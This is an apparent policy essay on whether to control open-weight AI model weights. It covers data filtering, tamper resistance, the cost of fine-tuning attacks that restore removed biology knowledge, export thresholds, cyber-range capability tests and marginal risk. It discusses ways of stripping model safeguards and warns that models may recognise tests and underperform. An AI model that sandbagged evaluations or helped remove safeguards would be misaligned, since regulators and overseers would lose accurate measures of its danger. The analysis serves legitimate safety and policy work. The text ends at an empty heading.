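The filter first searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the weaker version, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stronger version discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text, much of it presumably harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

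The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, or word fragments, of specialist biology text. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout. Safeguards added after training have typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering was more than ten times as durable.

The researchers also compared filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Both methods suppressed the knowledge about equally well before anyone altered the models. But circuit breaking quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

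Filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this at first, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

This matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model. That is a fair point about single facts. Their questions tested little more, because they designed each one to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It is harder to predict whether a model with no background in a field could find and combine many sources. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own fields better than novices do and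 that the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrower scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which don't depend on specific facts. They add that OpenAI's filtering seemed ineffective for gpt-oss. How to filter hacking knowledge is an open problem because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend computers.

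### How much filtering costs to undo

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what other safeguards withstand, but the cost would hardly deter anyone planning a serious crime. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model costs less than $100. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts it at about $200.

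O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but suggest that good training data may be the main obstacle. They used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents, whose creators had spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien's team therefore thinks that a suitable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Nobody has established how good the data would need to be. An attacker could collect the data once and use it on every filtered model that came out.

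Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how these costs change with a model's size. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models and barely affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost about $80 for the largest model.

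The cost of recovery grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights between the 650-million and 3-billion-weight models. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000. This is a long extrapolation from one family of protein models, and language models may behave differently, but it suggests that filtering could be an obstacle for an individual who wants to alter a very large model, though not for a government or a well-funded group.

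A newer method may raise the cost further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to be worse at predicting such text. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did when the data had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the computing for an attack would cost perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. As with TAR's first results, these figures come from the method's own developers.

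Outside testing has raised doubts about filtering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model that lacks information can still learn it quickly. In their tests, an attacker could erase the *Deep Ignorance* models' measured advantage with few resources.

### When the cost of removal matters

Whether a removal cost of $100 or $100,000 is high enough to protect a safeguard depends on what else an attacker could do with the money. Let *R* be the cost of removing the safeguard, and *E* the cost of getting equally useful help elsewhere, such as from another open-weight model, a paid specialist or a model the attacker trains from scratch. Both costs include computing, data, skilled work, delay and the risk of getting caught. A sensible attacker chooses the cheaper option, so the help costs the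 lower of *R* and *E*.

If removing the safeguard (*R*) costs more than getting the same dangerous help elsewhere (*E*), releasing the model does not make that help any cheaper, and strengthening the safeguard further would achieve nothing. If *R* is lower than *E*, the release reduces the cost of the help from *E* to *R*. A safeguard therefore keeps dangerous help expensive only when both costs are high. When *E* is close to zero, because an equally capable model without the safeguard is already online, even a perfect safeguard prevents very little.

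Suppose a small group wants specialist help that a filtered open-weight model can't give. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Illustrative cost | Without AI assistance | With a capable AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for fine-tuning | $200 | $200 |
| Finding and checking the training data | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Engineering work | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total cost of removal (*R*)** | **$50,200** | **$7,200** |
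| **Same help elsewhere (*E*)** | **$40,000** | **$25,000** |

Without AI assistance, getting help elsewhere is cheaper for the group than removing the safeguard, so the safeguard is good enough. With an AI assistant that can sort scientific papers and run the fine-tuning, removal becomes the cheaper option. The assistant also makes the alternatives cheaper, but in this example it lowers the cost of removal much more, because most of that cost was skilled work that the assistant can do. The released model now saves the group $17,800, although nobody has changed the model or invented a new attack.

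The Forum post makes the same argument about expertise. AI companies are trying to build models that can automate AI research, and fine-tuning a model is a fairly simple example of that research. A developer also can't rely on the AI assistant to refuse to help, since the group could use an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has already removed.

*E* cannot exceed the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost is falling. The post estimates that Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, cost about $10 million to train. If only hardware improves, cutting computing costs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, a safeguard must cost about $27,000 to remove today if it is still to cost $10,000 to remove in three years. If algorithms also keep improving at their estimated recent rate, the safeguard must cost about $700,000 to remove today. The post treats the faster rate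 as uncertain because progress in algorithms tends to come in jumps.

People share altered models, so a regulator would have to estimate *R* for whoever is most able and willing to publish one. That person may be a hobbyist with no interest in weapons. Filtering has some advantage here, because a hobbyist who objects to refusals has little reason to collect hazardous biology papers.

### Why filtering lasts longer

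Fine-tuning on harmless text shows most clearly how filtering differs from TAR. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on biology text that its developers had never meant it to forget. This shouldn't have taught the model any of the restricted material, yet its score on the restricted questions largely recovered, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, no hazardous knowledge reappeared. The comparison is not exact because the two texts were different, but circuit breaking failed on the same Wikipedia text.

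To defeat TAR, an attacker has to find a way past a barrier, and there may be an easy one. To defeat a filter, an attacker generally has to supply the missing knowledge, either in the prompt or through further training. That usually takes longer, although Rosati and colleagues' work suggests it doesn't have to. How quickly a model learns a subject also depends on what else it knows and how its weights are arranged. *DETER* supports this, since its models were much harder to teach than models that had simply never seen the material.

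Filtering is therefore the best candidate for an open-weight safeguard that users can't easily remove, and it works mainly because the model lacks the dangerous ability. To test a filtered model against the modifiability criterion, a team would fine-tune it on hazardous material, give it search tools and measure what it could then do. A team applying the capability criterion would run the same tests. If the model still fell well short of a dangerous level, it could be released under either criterion.

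If an open-weight model had a dangerous ability but its safeguards could not be removed, a capability criterion would control it and a modifiability criterion would not. TAR was an attempt to build such safeguards, but Casper and colleagues report that none has withstood outside testers for more than several hundred fine-tuning steps. If officials applied the modifiability criterion strictly, they would therefore allow the release of hardly any open-weight model that a capability criterion would control. If they relied on developers' own durability figures, they could allow the release of dangerous models.

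## What would a capability criterion measure, and would it work?

A capability criterion requires officials to find out what a model can do with its safeguards removed. American and European lawmakers have already written rules roughly like this. Some list the dangerous abilities, while others are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, on the assumption that more calculations produce more ability.

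### A definition that ignored safeguards

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against these uses.

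This is close to a pure capability criterion. Ease of modification mattered only as part of measuring ability. Officials had to consider the model a user could easily produce as well as the one the developer supplied. A translation model would not have met the definition merely because users could retrain it.

However, the order only required reports to the government, and it included no test for whether a model met its definition. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a small specialist model can be dangerous in its own field. So although the order defined the hazard by ability, it identified most models by computing power. Özcan and colleagues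 note that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The export entry of January 2025

In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a computing threshold to the American export control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights anywhere, and officials would normally refuse one unless the weights were going to one of 18 friendly destinations, such as Japan or the United Kingdom. The rule put no new limits on hosted access.

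BIS noted in its reasoning that anyone who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. But it did not make removability a condition of control, so a developer could not have avoided the entry by making its model tamper-resistant.

Exporters had to count all the operations used in training, including later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect data. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single AI model, exporters also had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, they had to count the operations used to train it as well. Without this provision, a company could have trained a very large model, used it to generate training data for a smaller one, and exported the smaller one freely.

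Three exemptions narrowed the entry:

- Published weights were exempt, however much computing had gone into them.
- A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the most capable published model. The comparison used an aggregate of common benchmarks and the most efficient published training methods.
- A model derived from published weights was exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the figure in the previous exemption, whichever was higher. (The preamble to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself has the larger number.)

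BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". It also exempted closed models weaker than those freely available, since there is little reason to steal them.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Shortly before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

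### A worked example

BIS included a formula for counting operations. If a model uses all of its *N* weights on every piece of training data (a token, for a language model), each piece takes about 2*N* operations to process and another 4*N* to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* pieces therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Suppose also that the best published model has 375 billion weights and was trained on the same amount of data with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and that nobody could match it with fewer. A quarter of 9 × 10²⁵ is 2.25 × 10²⁵, so the limit for derived models is the higher figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵.

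| Model | Total operations | Result under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| The closed model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed |
| The same model, after its developer posts the weights | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Exempt, because the weights are public |
| A private version of the published model, with 2 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Exempt, because the extra training is below the limit |
| A private version of the published model, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed |
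| A more efficient closed model with the same abilities as the first | 6 × 10²⁵ | No licence needed |

If someone then publishes a much better model, which others would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the closed model and the private version with more training no longer need a licence, because both are now behind the best published model.

The table also shows the entry's two main weaknesses as a capability criterion. The first and last models can do the same things, but only the less efficient one needs a licence. And the developer of the first model can escape control by publishing the weights.

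### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates models that companies supply in the EU, wherever the models come from. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold because of their abilities or reach. Computing power is therefore less decisive than it was under 4E091, where it was the main test.

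The Act is also stricter than 4E091 about the largest open models. Under 4E091, publication exempted a model of any size. The Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the developer of such a model has to evaluate it, test it against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

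Limits of this kind don't catch the modifications that matter most for misuse. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether 305 million tokens of training could restore dangerous biological knowledge. For a model with a trillion weights, BIS's formula puts that training at about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what 4E091 allowed. Removing refusals can take even less computing. The generous limits spare small firms that adapt a model to their own language or trade, but the amount of computing used in a modification barely predicts its effect on dangerous abilities.

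### Does computing power track ability?

Regulators like using computing power as a criterion because it is easy to apply. Developers choose a computing budget before they start training, so they know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, and two officers with the same records should get the same total. BIS called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that models of a given design perform better when trained with more of it. BIS also said that better measures might appear and that it would consider them.

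Training compute has become a poor proxy for capability. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes training after the main run, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

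Most of these models would therefore not have needed a licence under 4E091, even though their developer kept the weights private. In January 2025, government experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Frontier models in 2026 were presumably more capable than the ones the experts had in mind, and some reached that level with less computing.

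Developers have learned to get more ability out of each operation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to gains in computing efficiency. 4E091 had no mechanism for lowering its main threshold as efficiency improved. It allowed for efficiency only in the exemption for models behind the best published one, which provided that the figure should not fall as algorithms improved. Otherwise, a better training method could have suddenly brought an exempt model back under control.

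Lowering the computing threshold would help only partly. Suppose one developer used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2024 and another used the same amount in 2026. The newer model may be far more dangerous, but no single computing threshold can separate the two. A regulator could set a lower threshold for newer models, but would have to measure what those models can do to know how low to set it.

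*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that companies compare models by a different proxy, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to follow instructions (lower is better). Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

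However, Kaplan points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity still gain ability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A perplexity limit would therefore let dangerous abilities keep growing in models that comply with it.

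A general score from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, does reflect later training. The exemption for weaker closed models in 4E091 would have needed something like it. Such an index also helps people notice changes in the pace of AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. But general scores don't isolate the abilities that worry governments. A model that knows a great deal about viruses and one whose developer filtered virology out of its training data could both score very well on mathematics and programming.

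These measures are most useful for deciding which models to test. Özcan and colleagues similarly consider size an imperfect but informative proxy. Some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and an export office could reasonably skip the smallest unless they were trained for a sensitive speciality. A model above the threshold would then need a direct test.

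### Testing the ability itself

The most direct way to test whether a model helps people do harm is to have people try it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how this could work for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. The difference is often called "uplift".

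Uplift studies come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 25% with it. With 100 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −8 to +38 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. Measured uplift also depends on what the group without the model may use. It will be smaller if they have a search engine and an older model than if they have only textbooks.

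Hacking is easier to test because the model can do the whole task itself. AISI uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. In early tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

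AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

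AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right condition for a capability criterion, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to leave its safeguards on, but it makes the results a poor guide to what an OpenAI customer could do. Testers need the developer's help to turn off a closed model's safeguards, but can turn off an open-weight model's safeguards themselves.

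The range was easier to attack than a real network in some ways. No security team was watching for intruders, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, so a regulator could not conclude that either model would succeed against a well-defended company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the head start, so the test detected a large difference between the models.

A second tester found a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on security challenges that involve real software and hardware:

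| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On AISI's range, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. On Irregular's challenges it rose substantially but stayed well below 100%, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest ones. Both results can be right, because a model that reliably breaks into one network may still fail to find new flaws in particular products. But a regulator's assessment would depend heavily on which test it chose. Irregular's difficulty labels are also unreliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones.

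### Where to draw the line

Test results don't determine how much ability is too much. Many developers name the intolerable abilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This resembles the 2023 executive order's definition, except that developers typically treat such an ability as intolerable only if the safeguards are insufficient.

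The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 adapts this approach to open weights. Tse and colleagues combine four considerations:

- Where and under what oversight people will use the model.
- Who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to the developer's.
- What a well-resourced group could get the model to do through fine-tuning.
- How well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

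A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. A developer can assess a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the framework requires an assessment of the most harmful version anyone could make from the weights. It also treats open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability, because more people can alter them and nobody can supervise their use.

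The result puts a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer may release a green model openly if even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, such as giving access only to vetted researchers or through a hosted service. A developer should suspend the release of a red model. Tse and colleagues take their definitions of red lines from a companion framework covering areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

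This is useful guidance for a developer, but it would be hard to administer as an export rule. The framework gives no numerical thresholds for open-weight models and recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four considerations, so two licensing officers could easily disagree. Resilience also varies by country. A model may be tolerable in a country with good cyber defences but not in one without them. Weights posted online reach both, so a cautious regulator would have to consider the less resilient country.

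An enforceable threshold would need to be more specific. For hacking, it might apply to any model that completes a named cyber range in at least two of thirty attempts, at no more than $1,000 per attempt, after testers have removed its refusals and spent up to $100,000 on fine-tuning. These numbers are illustrative, but the rule would need to specify the task, the tester's resources, the number of attempts and the success rate so that two competent laboratories could check each other's work.

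### Tests that find too little

A test can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for "low" and "high" elicitation because better prompts, tools and supporting software can raise the same model's score. Tests may underestimate open-weight models more than closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI thinks its cyber tests may slightly underestimate open models because nobody had tuned the models for the tests.

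Chance can also make a test miss an ability. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will fail ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a tester would then record no ability. With thirty attempts, the risk falls to about 4%. For many open-weight models, extra attempts are affordable for both testers and attackers. According to The Decoder, a long run on an AISI range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

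Regulators can answer this objection by requiring a strong testing effort, such as OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, and then leaving a margin. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, which only feed a model questions and read its answers, give a lower bound on its worst behaviour, whereas simulated tampering gives a better estimate of the upper limit. Because tampering modifies the model directly, they want auditors of open-weight models to have full access to the weights and internal states. The size of the margin could depend on how much the score was still rising when the testers stopped. A small margin may be enough if doubling the budget barely changed the result, but if the score was still rising steeply, the testers have not found the limit.

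More worryingly, the model might recognise the test and underperform. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. More attempts would not correct the underperformance, since the model might hold back every time.

Testers with access to the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well, which should make it harder for the model to perform below its ability. They can also look for relevant knowledge inside the network. Neither method is certain to work. The objection that a model may detect a test and underperform applies at least as strongly to tests of safeguards, because a model that can detect a test of its hacking skill can probably also detect a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

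### Improvement after the test

A model's abilities can grow after officials have cleared it. AISI saw something similar with a closed model. It tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer version that did better and completed both of the ranges AISI was then using. The developer had made that change and could have withdrawn the model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that outsiders have improved.

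Ivanov's estimate gives some idea of how much released models could be improved. If models with equally good base training keep getting more capable, then much of the progress comes from later stages of training. Someone with enough money might apply next year's methods to this year's weights. But the estimate compares different models, so it doesn't establish how much any one old model could gain.

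Part of the answer is to retest models when they change. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests of the affected parts after any material change to a model's training data, later training, design, tools or how people can obtain it. If a government required companies to classify substantially altered models before export, it could judge each change by its effect on dangerous abilities instead of by the computing it took. This would correct the weakness in 4E091's modification limits.

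Retesting can't help once weights are public, so the first decision needs a safety margin. The regulator would estimate how much attackers' methods might improve over, say, two years and allow the release of only those models that would probably still be below the capability threshold. As a result, some models that never become dangerous would stay closed. A modifiability criterion wouldn't require this estimate, but it would control every model that users can alter.

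### Abilities that defenders need

Many dangerous abilities are also useful for preventing harm. A model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner fix its vulnerabilities. BIS cited research on defences against cyberattacks as one reason not to control open weights, and Tse and colleagues add that open-weight models let defenders work on their own machines without depending on a few companies. A capability criterion would restrict the models best at this work.

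Supporters of the criterion can reply that it determines which models need a decision and need not determine the outcome. Officials could still approve a release if the benefits to defenders outweighed the harm, or allow restricted access first to give defenders a head start. They could also choose tests closer to what an attacker needs to do, since completing an intrusion into a company network is better evidence of danger than spotting errors in code.

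This reply is only partly convincing for open weights. A public download has no named recipient, so the regulator has to allow it for everyone or for no one. Restricted access also favours established organisations over small firms and volunteers who maintain important software. The choice of test can't fully separate attack from defence, because professional penetration testers also break into whole networks, with the owner's permission. Still, a capability criterion would deny defenders open access only to the few models with strong offensive skills, while a modifiability criterion would deny them open access to weaker models as well.

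### Thresholds that age

Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly in AI. AISI tracks progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Tasks become nearly three times as long in a year at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second, so a safety margin meant to last a year at the first rate could run out in about seven months at the second.

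Tests also become obsolete, because once a model succeeds every time, a range can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's evaluations that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them.

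Separating the legal threshold from the tests used to apply it answers part of this objection. A threshold such as "able to break into a typical company network without expert help" lasts longer than "better than the best model of 2025", which becomes obsolete within months. It may still have to change as defences improve. The regulator can keep this kind of threshold in the law and replace the tests as they stop being useful. It could also make each technical threshold expire unless officials renew it, as Wassenaar's members did with the 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption.

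A regulator can still identify dangerous models using tests that leading models already pass. If the line is the ability to complete Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly over it, and the regulator doesn't need to know by how much. Showing that a model is below the line is harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, observes that leading companies justify their releases partly by pointing to upper limits on the risk, which requires tests that models still fail. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved yet. That may work for mathematics, but it would be poorly suited to showing that a model can't help a novice grow a virus.

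A capability criterion therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Exempting uncertain models from licensing gives developers little reason to test thoroughly, and a dangerous model may be released as a result. But if those models need a licence, a small developer may be unable to afford the tests to prove that its model is harmless. Tse and colleagues suggest varying the scrutiny according to how a model compares with the best closed models, from light checks for those well behind to outside audits and the most intensive testing for any that are ahead. A regulator could divide the burden of proof in the same way. Models with modest general scores and no sensitive speciality would not need a licence unless officials found a specific danger, while the developer of a model near the frontier would have to show that it stayed below the capability threshold with its safeguards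 removed.

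## Does wide availability justify leaving model weights uncontrolled?

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can still object that control would be pointless because people can already download something similar. Supporters of encryption exports made the same case in the 1990s. The argument has three steps:

1. People can easily get an equivalent elsewhere.
2. Restricting one source therefore changes little.
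3. The harm that remains is tolerable.

If all three are true, a government may as well leave the item uncontrolled. But each needs its own evidence, because a product can be easy to get and still do intolerable harm.

### Checking each step

Encryption products were nearly perfect substitutes for one another. A message scrambled by a German program with a 128-bit key is as hard to read as one scrambled by an American program, and a competent programmer can write a new program from a published algorithm. But nobody can rebuild a leading AI model from a published paper without enormous amounts of data and computing power. Substitutes have to come from the few organisations able to train such models, and they may match the original in only some respects.

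AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On a longer simulated attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, could truthfully have said that the model's hacking skill already existed elsewhere, but that skill had not been available at such a low price or without a host who could monitor its use.

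American controls on encryption slowed its spread while they lasted, even though they restricted only one source. For model weights, the effect of restricting one source depends on whether the government has power over the others. AISI treats the months before open models catch up with closed ones as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. A control that preserved those months would have some value even if the abilities eventually spread anyway.

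Governments accepted the remaining harm from encryption largely because encryption benefited its users. For model weights, someone has to judge separately for each dangerous ability whether the benefit to users justifies accepting the remaining harm.

| Step | Mass-market encryption around 2000 | Model weights in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can easily get an equivalent | Largely true for anyone willing to install a separate program | True of abilities that open-weight models already have, but not of those found only in the newest closed models |
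| Restricting one source changes little | Partly true, since controls delayed adoption | True only if the government can't control the other sources |
| The remaining harm is tolerable | Governments judged that the benefits outweighed it | Depends on the ability |

### How weights differ from encryption

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a crime but can't carry one out. Most uses of a general AI model are harmless too, but they also include attack, and GLM-5.3 can build working exploits on its own. (Defenders can use the same skill, so the difference is one of degree.)

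The danger from encryption also levelled off. Once a cipher is too strong for an intelligence agency to break, an even stronger one makes little difference to that agency. A strong program from 2000 could therefore remain a reasonable substitute for newer ones. AI models are still gaining abilities, so a model available for download last year may be a poor substitute for this year's best model.

Availability also can't justify releasing the first open-weight model with a given ability, because that release makes the ability available. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is well ahead of open-weight models at hacking. If OpenAI posted its weights tomorrow, it couldn't defend the decision by pointing to an equal model already online. Developers who later released equal models could point to GPT-6.2 Astra, but its release would already have done most of the damage.

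A closed model's abilities can also become widely available through "distillation", which means training another model on its answers. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a commentary from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that the White House science adviser said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. If so, keeping Fable's weights private did not stop its abilities from spreading, and a regulator who wants to delay an open equivalent also has to consider who can query the closed model, and how much.

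Nobody can recall published weights or published encryption code, and ordinary software has the same problem. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued its AI tool for security testing after attackers abused it, but that independent copies remain online. Weights differ from encryption in how well officials understand what they are releasing. A cipher will do the same job in five years, but a model may turn out to have abilities that its testers missed, or gain new ones when somebody retrains it.

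### Marginal risk

The usual way to make the availability argument precise is to estimate a release's marginal risk:

**Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

This definition covers only harm, so a regulator still has to weigh that harm against the benefits of release. Applying it also requires forecasting what other developers will do. Suppose, for illustration, that a hacking ability causes $10 million of damage a month once it is openly available, and that a second open model with the same ability adds no further damage. A company wants to release a model with this ability now, and the regulator counts harm over the next three years.

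| What happens if the company does not release | Marginal risk of releasing now |
|---|---|
| An equal open model is already online | $0 |
| Another developer releases an equal model in five months | $50 million |
| Nobody else releases one for three years | $360 million |

The model is equally capable in every row, so a marginal risk of zero doesn't mean it is harmless. In the first row, people are already suffering $10 million of damage a month.

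Developers can also make the marginal risk look small by citing each other's plans. If two companies each expect the other to publish next month, each will calculate a marginal risk of only $10 million. But if neither would have published without that expectation, their releases together cause $360 million of damage. A regulator with power over both companies should compare the damage if both publish with the damage if neither does. If one company is foreign and outside the regulator's power, the regulator has to treat that company's plans as given.

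The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, centered its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on marginal risk, meaning the risks that open weights add to those from closed models and other existing technologies. It recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights for the time being, but collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The NTIA did not find open weights harmless, but thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good.

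### What has changed since 2024

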